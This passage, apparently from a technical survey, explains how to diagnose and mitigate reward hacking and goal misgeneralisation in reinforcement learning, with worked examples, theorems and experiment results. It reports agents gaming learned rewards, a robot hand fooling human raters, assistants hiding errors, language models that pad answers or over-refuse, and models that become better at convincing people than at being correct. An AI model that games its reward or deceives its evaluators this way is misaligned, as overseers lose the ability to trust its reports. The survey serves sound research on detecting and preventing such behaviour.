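The fourth sign can be a false alarm, because an agent that has truly surpassed the demonstrator should also score higher, so someone has to watch the episodes to check. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that work with images and text, proposes similar measures, including the gap between the reward and an independent judge and the rate of newly rewarded failures.

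A small random sample can miss a serious change. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25%. A developer who watched 20 random episodes before training and 20 after would expect to see about three failures of this kind and then five, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting the increase reliably takes hundreds of episodes. Watching the highest-scoring episodes is more efficient. Successes and wrong-drawer failures had similar scores, well above the rest, and before training they occurred in a ratio of 17 to 14. Roughly nine of the 20 highest-scoring episodes would therefore show the wrong drawer, so the developer could discover the problem before training began. That proportion would hardly change during training, so the developer could not rely on a rise to reveal the problem.

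The last record in the table takes little effort to collect because it doesn't require judging whether the agent succeeded. Pan and colleagues tested several versions of it, each comparing a new policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. On one traffic task, the best version gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 89% of the time. On other tasks, some versions were no better than guessing, and every version did poorly on at least one task. A policy can differ from a trusted one because it is better, so this measure is most useful for deciding when to inspect a policy more closely.

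The independent measure must not fail in the same cases as the learned reward. A second vision-language model may also misjudge the hover pose, and so may a person who watches video from the camera the reward uses. For the pot, the check needs a camera at a different angle or someone who looks at the lid in person.

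## Telling specification gaming from other failures

Suppose that after training, the robot arm carries the lid to the pot but holds it just above the rim until the episode ends. The learned reward may be higher for hovering than for covering the pot. Or it may be higher for covering the pot, but the agent never learned to do that, or learned something else that happened to work in the practice kitchen. These failures can look the same on video but need different repairs. Longer training may help if the reward is sound, but if the reward favors hovering, it makes the agent hover more reliably.

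### Comparing the bad policy with a good one

To find out whether the reward is at fault, a developer can run a policy that does the task properly in the situation where the agent failed, and compare the two learned returns. Suppose the returns are:

| Policy | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the pot | 3 | 2 |
| Hovers above the rim | 0 | 5 |

The learned reward gives hovering a higher return than covering, so the reward is at fault. If the two returns were swapped, the agent would earn 3 units less learned reward by hovering, and the developer should look for the fault in the training. If the returns were equal, the reward would also be at fault, because the agent would gain nothing by finishing.

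The developer only needs to know that one policy is better than the other, not the true returns of either. In a simulator with a known true reward, the better policy can come from training on that reward, which is how Tien and colleagues traced their robots' failures to the learned reward. On a real robot arm, the developer can replay an operator's recorded movements with the operator out of the camera's view, since a visible sleeve might raise the learned reward by itself. The developer can also use an earlier saved version of the agent if it behaved better, as some of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents did before their game scores collapsed.

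Both policies should start from the same states, as with any ranking by return. If the reward kept changing during training, the developer should use the version in use when the bad behaviour developed, since a fully trained GAIL discriminator would score both policies equally. The comparison covers only these two policies, so a reward that ranks covering above hovering might still rank knocking the pot over above both.

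### When the reward ranks them correctly

If the good policy has the higher learned return, the developer can check how the agent behaves in the environments where it trained.

| In training environments | In the new environment | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Weak optimisation |
| Succeeds | Acts clumsily or gets stuck | Skills that don't carry over |
| Succeeds | Competently does the wrong thing | Goal misgeneralisation |

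Weak optimisation can look much like gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models small text-based grid tasks and recorded both the reward the model observed and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the model should go round a circuit, and it earns reward at arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile, much like the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon. But it could have earned more reward by doing what the designer wanted. Its observed reward averaged only 9.4 per episode, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1.

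This doesn't fully rule out the reward as the cause. In the episode Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began only after step 36 of 50, so the low total partly reflects what the model did before. A fairer test would compare a policy that completes laps with one that loops from the first step. When Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward, that reward rose but the hidden score didn't improve. They attribute this to the models settling on a locally rewarding habit before trying anything better.

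The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

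The reward was correct throughout. In a level with a moved coin, fetching the coin earns 10 and running past it earns 0, so the reward ranks the good policy higher. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that the unintended behaviour scores highly when the reward is misspecified and poorly when the goal has misgeneralised.

They also tested what the agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. When they let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. But the agent's *critic*, the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

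Success rates alone can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the original levels got the coin in 59% of the levels where it could be anywhere, only slightly more often than a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves, which got it in 55.5%. A developer should therefore also measure how often a policy that ignores the goal would succeed by accident.

Losing skills in a new environment is a different failure from using them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and accumulated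 more and more negative reward. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation, and it was the worse one, because the agent could have avoided the negative reward by standing still.

Shah and colleagues require that the agent could have done the intended task in the new setting, and they provisionally count it as capable if a little further tuning would be enough. This suggests testing agents by training them briefly on the correct reward in the new environment and seeing whether they recover quickly. More varied training can prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

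The developer also has to compare the policies in a situation where the two goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the substitute goal there at the expense of the true one. The original CoinRun levels are not distinguishing, because running right and fetching the coin earn the same 10 points.

A learned reward could produce the same behaviour for a different reason. Suppose someone records expert players on the original levels and fits a reward to the recordings. Every recording ends with the player at the coin and near the wall, so the fitted reward may be for reaching the wall. If so, an agent trained on it would also run past a moved coin, but it would score well for doing so. This agent and Langosco and colleagues' agent would look the same on video, but each agent's return under its own training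 reward would distinguish them, because only this agent's reward is higher for running past the coin than for fetching it.

### Tracing a faulty reward to its cause

If the bad policy has the higher learned return, the next step is to find out how the reward went wrong. The main causes leave different signs:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Deceived judge | The judge approves of the bad episode from the original view and rejects it from a better one |
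| Spurious feature | Changing one feature changes the score, although the outcome is the same |
| Ambiguity | A correct reward explains the demonstrations equally well |
| Wrong behavioural model | A correct reward explains the demonstrations less well |

Many methods supplement demonstrations with a person who compares clips or labels successes. The easiest test is to show this person the bad episode exactly as they would have seen it during training. If they approve of it, the learned reward has reproduced their judgement, and that judgement is wrong.

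In the work behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and the agent trained on a reward fitted to their choices. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen although the hand held nothing. Dharna and colleagues explain that the judges saw the scene from a single angle. More labels from the same people, watching from that angle, would not have exposed the error. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

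Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this failure mathematically. If judges see only part of what happens, then even with unlimited comparisons, the learned return of an episode is the return that the judges believe it earned, up to a constant. Call this G_obs and the true return G. The *overestimation error* is

max(0, G_obs − G)

If a real grasp is worth 1 and the judges are sure that the hovering hand has grasped the object, the error is 1. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy maximises G_obs on average but isn't truly optimal, it must look better than it is, give up true return to look better to the judges, or both. The proof assumes that each state always looks the same to the judges. Their example is a software assistant that hides error messages, so that a failed installation looks like a clean one. Something similar can happen with written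 answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

If the judge rejects the bad episode, or there is no judge, the developer can edit the reward's inputs, for example by swapping the colours of two cubes. A score that follows the colour indicates that the reward relies on a spurious feature.

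The developer can distinguish ambiguity from a wrong behavioural model by writing down a rough reward that ranks the two policies correctly and calculating how probable it makes the demonstrations under the assumed behavioural model. In the pot task, a reward for the lid's final position and one for the gripper's final position may make the recordings equally probable. The recordings are then ambiguous, and one in which the two positions differ would resolve the ambiguity. For the operator with the off-centre camera, a reward for centring the lid makes the recordings far less probable than one for putting it on the left, so the behavioural model is more likely to be at fault. More recordings from that operator would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that the lid belongs on the left.

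The rough reward could also explain the demonstrations better than the learned one, which would mean the fitting procedure failed to find a good solution. But a rough reward may fit badly just because it is rough, so this test is suggestive but not conclusive.

Ambiguous training data and reliance on a spurious feature can overlap as causes of failure. In Hwang and colleagues' cube tasks, colour and size always went together in training, so the data were ambiguous and the network relied on colour, the spurious feature. New data with the colours swapped would address both problems. If the training data already contain such cases and the network still relies on colour, more of the same data may not be enough.

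### How many rewards are hackable

The table of returns at the start of this section shows what Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a *hackable* pair of rewards. Two rewards with returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can raise one return and lower the other. For example, switching from covering to hovering raises the learned return from 2 to 5 and lowers the true return from 3 to 0.

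A reward can be hackable without being misspecified. If we add a third policy that covers the pot and wipes the hob, with a true return of 6 and a learned return of 9, both rewards have the same best policy, so maximising the learned reward does no harm. An agent that never discovers wiping may still settle on hovering, because the pair of rewards remains hackable. Conversely, a reward of zero everywhere is useless but never hackable, because no change of policy raises its return.

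Skalse and colleagues call a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A non-trivial learned reward must therefore rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or some change of policy will raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other.

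The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each policy is then a point with the values of F as its coordinates, and each reward defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ at all, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. (Differences such as potential shaping don't count here, because no change of policy can exploit them.) The theorem holds for any set of policies with room for a small step in every direction.

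An example from the paper, with a small addition, shows why random choices matter. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, and the learned reward is the same except that it gives 0 for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, no choice of rooms has a higher learned return and a lower true return than another, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the robot can choose at random, it can clean the attic with a probability of 60% and do nothing else, which earns 0.6 under both rewards. This is a higher learned return but a lower true return than always cleaning only the kitchen, which has a learned return of 0 and a true return of 1.

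The theorem still applies if we restrict the policies to those within a small margin of the best, or to those that are almost deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. It does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, a finite set allows some unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result by adding the condition that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so with only two policies, two non-trivial rewards must either agree completely or be hackable.

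In the finite case, a suitable reward is guaranteed to exist, but the learned reward may not be suitable. If the learned reward counted only the attic, it would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even if the policies made no random choices. But a developer choosing only among five saved policies can check all ten pairs directly.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. Their theorem supports the claim about hackability much better than the claim about safety. Under their definition, a learned reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, however slight the difference and even if no agent would find those policies. A dishwashing reward, for example, would count as hackable for giving a low score to solving climate change. The researchers acknowledge that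 the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Because nearly every learned reward is hackable by this definition, asking whether one is hackable does little to diagnose specification gaming. It is more useful to ask whether the particular agent moved to a worse policy with a higher learned return.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to that question, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the learned or hand-written reward has a lower true return than a chosen base policy. Whether a failure qualifies then depends on what counts as the true reward. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, for example, training made the robot open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. That is reward hacking if the true reward penalises opening the wrong drawer heavily enough, but not if it counts only successes.

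### Whether exploiting a learned reward counts as gaming

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, explicitly include learned rewards in specification gaming, and the robot hand is one of their examples. Someone could object that nobody specified the learned reward. The developer supplied demonstrations or comparisons, and a network generalised wrongly from them. On this view, rewarding the hand for hovering is more like the CoinRun agent's failure than the badly written Lego reward, because the training data was sound, although the error was in the reward network rather than the policy.

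The objection is right about where the error can arise. But the agent trains on a learned reward the same way it trains on a written one, and in both cases it scores well without achieving the goal. It therefore seems reasonable to call the behaviour gaming, as long as the word describes only the behaviour and not its cause.

Distinguishing a faulty reward from the gaming it allows also prevents some practical mistakes. A developer who looks only for gaming may approve a faulty reward because the current agent is too weak to exploit it. If the developer instead treats the behaviour as the fault and adds a penalty for hovering, the agent may find another pose that the reward scores too highly.

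### Inferring what an agent is pursuing

Comparing returns requires access to the reward and some idea of what the agent is doing wrong. A developer who has only the trained agent can apply inverse reinforcement learning to the agent itself. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid world, where they calculated whether a path was more likely to come from an agent heading for some square or from a policy with no goal. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the old goal square was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for one that got lost. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

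Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply the idea to language models. They compare a model after reward training, π_E, with the same model before it, π₀, and assume that training made each answer τ more or less likely according to

π_E(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Luo and colleagues used a formula of this kind to predict behaviour from a reward, whereas IR³ works backwards from the behaviour. If padded answers rise from 10% to 30% of the total and concise ones fall from 90% to 70%, the inferred reward for padding is higher by β(log 3 − log 0.78), or about 1.35β.

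Calculating this for every possible answer is infeasible, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contains four answers from the original model. They use the network's score as the inferred reward. A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, then splits each score into contributions from a few features that people can interpret. To find suspicious features, they collect answers that earned a high reward without being good. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on these answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.

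For a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it found refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. The flagged features' contribution to the score ranked an exploitative answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of exploitation, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward.

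In tests with five known reward models, the inferred reward ranked answers much as the original did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but many other rewards could also explain the change in behaviour. A more serious limitation for diagnosis is that the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploitation, so it is more useful for explaining a failure someone has already noticed than for finding new ones.

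IR³ also can't determine by itself whether the reward or the training was at fault, because it infers a reward from the model's behaviour without examining the one the developer used. If the inferred reward favours padding, the developer still has to score padded and concise versions of the same answers with the original reward. If the padded versions score higher, the original reward is at fault. Otherwise, the model learned to pad its answers for some other reason.

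## Correcting the reward and limiting the damage

If the problem lies in the reward, a developer can correct it, limit how hard the agent optimises it, or do both. Correcting it takes the least work before training, when the agent has not yet learned to exploit any errors.

### Removing false positives before training

False positives usually do more harm than missed successes. Suppose a success detector fires on a share p of real successes and a share q of failures, and a policy succeeds with probability s. Its average reward per episode is

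ps + q(1 − s) = q + (p − q)s

If p and q did not depend on the policy, the reward would rise with s whenever p > q, and both kinds of error would only slow learning. But the agent can push q towards 1 by repeating failures that fool the detector, as in the hover-pose example. It can't exploit missed successes in this way. At worst, they lead it to prefer the kinds of success that the detector recognises, or leave it with too little reward to learn anything.

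Gumbsch and colleagues designed their method, Demo2Reward, to remove false positives like those that their nut-and-peg agent exploited. It leaves the vision-language model's weights alone and searches for a better written instruction:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the first frame and end one frame later each time. A person labels whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.
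2. Show a second vision-language model the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and some misjudged clips, and have it write a new instruction.
3. Score all the clips with the new instruction, and keep it if it does better.

Each search runs for 100 rounds, and the developer keeps the best result of ten searches. With ten recordings of 30 frames each, this takes about 300,000 judgements, but the instruction then stays fixed and adds no cost during training. The search maximises

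(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

Under this objective, reducing the false positive rate by one percentage point raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00, and a perfect one scores only 1.01. Once a search reaches an instruction that rejects everything, it rarely finds a better one, so the method runs several searches.

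The table shows the results for four simulated tasks, each with three demonstrations.

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes recognised before | Successes recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

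In PickPlace-Can, a robot has to put a can into the right container. The revised instruction requires the can to be stable and the gripper to have let go and stopped moving, so many of the missed successes are probably clips that end just after the can has landed. The policy experiments gave rewards only at the end of an episode, so an agent that finishes the task and moves away would still get its reward. The loss looks more serious for the square nut, where an agent needs about 15 successes to earn one reward if the misses are random.

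The zeros somewhat overstate how well the revised instructions work, since the search chose each instruction from about a thousand candidates using these same clips. Training a policy is a better test. On PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square, policies trained with the revised instruction succeeded more often than those trained with the original one. On four other simulated tasks, the revision raised success rates by up to 40%. Policies trained on the true reward peaked at only about 60–80% on those four tasks, and policies trained with the revised instruction came close to matching them on one. In the two tasks where Gumbsch and colleagues tried simpler changes, a larger model was no better, and adding a demonstration video to the prompt made the policies worse.

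On the real robot, the search used ten demonstrations of covering the pot. The revised instruction worked about as well as the hand-written test. After about 100 training episodes, the success rate averaged over three runs was 20% higher with the revised instruction than with the original.

Some of the revised instructions have strange requirements. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout, and one for closing a box requires the box to be off the table, which is not part of the task. The search presumably kept such cues because they helped to separate late clips from early ones. Policies trained with the box instruction did about as well as those trained with other versions, but if the cue is missing in a new scene, the reward model may reject every success. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if visual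 conditions change, and suggest recording from several camera angles. A developer can read the instruction and delete the green dot requirement, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

The clips also limit which errors the search can find. They include a lid held just above the rim, which the revised pot instruction explicitly rules out, but no failed attempts. Deliberately corrupted demonstrations, like those SOLE-R1 used, can supply some of the missing failures.

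### Repairing the reward during training

Some errors become visible only after an agent has exploited them. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this in Atari games by updating the whole reward as the agent trained. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty reward r₀ and learn a correction g:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r₀(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

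Preference-Based Reward Repair is based on the idea that a reward may be right almost everywhere, in which case correcting a few steps should take less data than learning a new reward. In the experiments, r₀ is a hand-written reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations.

In each round, the developer trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a *reference policy*, such as one cloned from a few demonstrations. A judge compares episodes from the two policies, and a neural network learns g from all the comparisons so far. If the trained policy has found a loophole, the judge compares that behaviour with the reference policy's more ordinary behaviour.

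The network minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, which is low when the corrected reward gives the preferred episode a higher return.
- L⁺ penalises any correction to pairs of episodes that r₀ already ranks correctly. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction over episode τ.
- L⁻ applies to pairs that r₀ ranks wrongly, and it penalises only corrections to the preferred episode.

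Suppose r₀ gives hovering above the pot a return of 5 and covering it a return of 2, and the judge prefers covering. The correction could raise the return for covering by 4 or lower the return for hovering by 4. L_pref is the same either way, but L⁻ is 16 for the first option and 0 for the second, so the network learns to lower the return for hovering.

In one test task, a robot should water every tomato in a small grid, but r₀ also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few of them. With L_pref alone, the network raised the reward along the reference policy's route, and the new agent followed that route without looking for the other tomatoes. Lowering the reward at the sprinkler instead preserves the original reward for watering those tomatoes. The method assumes that most harmful errors are overestimates of the reward,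 but it reduces λ₁ and λ₂ as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so it can still fix underestimates.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tomato task and on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. A program made the comparisons from the true return, with some random errors. On all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the usual loss. After two rounds, it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. The final policies outperformed the reference policy on every task. The developer doesn't need a good reference policy, since replacing it with an untrained, random one made little difference.

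The method needs many comparisons, from 361 per round in the traffic and tomato tasks to 6,241 in the pandemic task. The larger number comes from pairing each of 79 episodes of one policy with each of 79 episodes of the other, so a person would have to make thousands of judgements about only 158 episodes. As in the Atari games, the agent also has to carry out each exploit before the judge can reject it, which would be unacceptable with a real patient.

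The repaired rewards mostly passed the retraining test. New policies trained on them did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, however, training for much longer than during the repair eventually undid the improvement, probably because the comparisons covered only exploits that an agent could find in a shorter run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair, which means that the repair holds only for a certain amount of optimisation.

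The starting reward must also contain some information about the task. When the researchers started from a random neural network in the tomato task, the method did not reach near-optimal performance. A reward learned from 20 recordings is far more informative than a random network, and the method should suit it if its main errors are overestimates, such as overrating the hover pose. A bigger concern is that a human judge can be deceived, whereas the program always based its comparisons on the true return.

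### Penalising departure from a trusted policy

A developer who cannot collect more judgements can instead keep the agent close to behaviour that is known to be acceptable, by maximising

J_r̂(π) − λD(π, π₀)

where π₀ is a trusted policy, such as a clone of the operator, and D is a *divergence*, a measure of how much two policies differ. The penalty discourages the agent from going where the learned reward is least reliable.

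The choice of D matters. Developers of language models usually apply the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the two policies' action probabilities. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show how this can fail in the insulin task, where the flawed reward favours saving money. At each step, the agent gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy would. Each action looks nearly normal, but the differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

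Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. They recommend the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

√χ² rises much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does something that the trusted policy rarely does. Suppose the trusted policy spends 0.1% of its time in the hover pose and the new policy spends half its time there. The KL divergence between their state-visit distributions is 2.8, and √χ² is 16. If the trusted policy spent only 0.001% of its time in the pose, the KL divergence would rise to 5.1, but √χ² would rise to 158.

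The chi-squared version also comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the trusted policy's own steps. For any policy that stays within what the trusted policy at least occasionally does,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward on that policy's steps. With ρ = 0.6, a learned gain of 2 and χ² = 5, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² rises to 13 and the learned gain stays the same, the bound falls to −1.5, so the policy could be worse than the trusted one. The formula can also guide the choice of λ, which should be smaller when ρ is higher. But a developer without the true reward can only estimate ρ.

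Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the same four kinds of task and on a language model. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin. The penalty on actions uses the KL divergence, and the penalty on visits uses chi-squared. For the language model, which gives a single answer to each prompt, actions and visits are equivalent, so the last two penalties differ only in the divergence they use.

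| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than the trusted policy. Either penalty prevented the collapse, but in the insulin task only the penalty on visits improved much on the trusted policy. For the language model, the difference between the divergences is within the variation between runs. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best λ for each method.

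The penalty can also block improvements, because it applies to every departure from the trusted policy, good or bad. In the pandemic row, training on the true reward improved on the trusted policy by 9.6 points, but the penalised agent gained only 1.1. Suppose the cloned operator uses a faster way to cover the pot once in 1,000 attempts and stops in the hover pose equally often, and the learned reward gives both a return of 1. Raising λ suppresses both equally, so no value of λ can make the agent prefer the faster method. This limits how far an agent can surpass its demonstrator. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used weaker trusted policies on some tasks, found that repairing the reward worked better than any of the penalties they tried.

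The trusted policy may also be less trustworthy than the person it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that staying close to an imitation of a demonstrator does not guarantee staying close to the demonstrator. Suppose the operator would never press the lid against the camera, but the clone, trained on only 20 recordings, gives this a probability of 1%. An agent that does it 1% of the time receives no penalty. One that always does it has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 from the clone. With λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.46, well below the reward of 1 it receives. In both cases, the agent's KL divergence from the operator is infinite, because the operator would never do this.

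More recordings may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the recordings and favours simple ones, cannot rule out simple behaviour in a new situation. An agent can therefore wait for a simple new event and then pursue nearly the maximum reward while incurring only a limited KL penalty. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly. Real policies are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and the researchers acknowledge that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. When they trained a language model with a KL penalty, it did exploit the imitator's inability to rule out simple behaviour, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

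### Treating the reward as evidence

A divergence penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour even where the reward is reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead try to identify which parts of a reward the agent can rely on. In their *inverse reward design*, the agent treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal and interprets it in light of the environment it was written for.

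In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, and the designer forgets to account for it in the reward. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it may go straight through.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training. If w̃ are the weights in the written reward and w are the true ones, then

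P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. Good training behaviour depends on the weight for grass, so the written reward is informative about it. Every possible weight for lava leads to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the agent remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

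The agent then samples several candidate rewards and chooses the path with the best worst case across them. Suppose each dirt square gives a reward of -1. The direct path crosses four dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses ten dirt squares.

| Candidate reward for a lava square | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| Average return | −7.3 | −10 |
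| Worst return | −24 | −10 |

An agent that planned with the average of the candidate rewards, as in Lazzati and Metelli's method, would cross the lava, while the cautious agent takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Cautious agents entered the lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for lava, which one of them classified as a target. The cautious agent went to a target that both sensors classified as one. In the pot task, it would likewise look for behaviour that scores well under both the lid-position and gripper-position rewards.

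The method also worked when the agent had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square, as long as the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Every method did much worse when the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier, probably because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

To simplify the calculation, the researchers tried treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The agent works out what the reward would make it do in training, then applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A developer with real demonstrations can skip the written reward and keep many rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of one.

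Unlike average-case planning, worst-case planning requires the developer to choose a zero point for the returns under each candidate reward. Adding a constant to all returns under one candidate doesn't change which path is best under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives a path its lowest return. For example, if the developer sets the zero point so that one action earns 0 under every candidate, the agent will choose another action only if it earns more than 0 under all of them. In these maps, using the average behaviour in training as the zero point worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary.

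The cautious agent also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it should ask the designer about uncertain cases, which would help, but not if none of the candidate rewards resembled the true one. The method is also limited to rewards that are weighted sums of given features, and its inference involves solving planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in a complex environment.

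Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, connect cautious planning with divergence penalties. They consider every reward that has a correlation of ρ with the learned one on the trusted policy's steps, and maximise the return under the worst of them. If G is the learned gain, this amounts to maximising

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²)

which is again a reward minus a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. The penalty is smaller than Laidlaw and colleagues' because it subtracts the part of the departure that the learned gain itself accounts for. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.6, G = 2 and χ² = 5, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.35 to 0.40.

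In experiments on the same five kinds of task, this method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its true returns were competitive. The worst-case comparison left out episodes that reached situations the trusted policy never visits. The worst reward in those situations can be arbitrarily bad, so the figures exclude the cases where an exploit would be hardest to foresee. Liu and colleagues also found no principled way to choose ρ and tried several values for each task. Setting ρ too low makes the agent overly cautious. They reduced this problem by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but this version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on other features.

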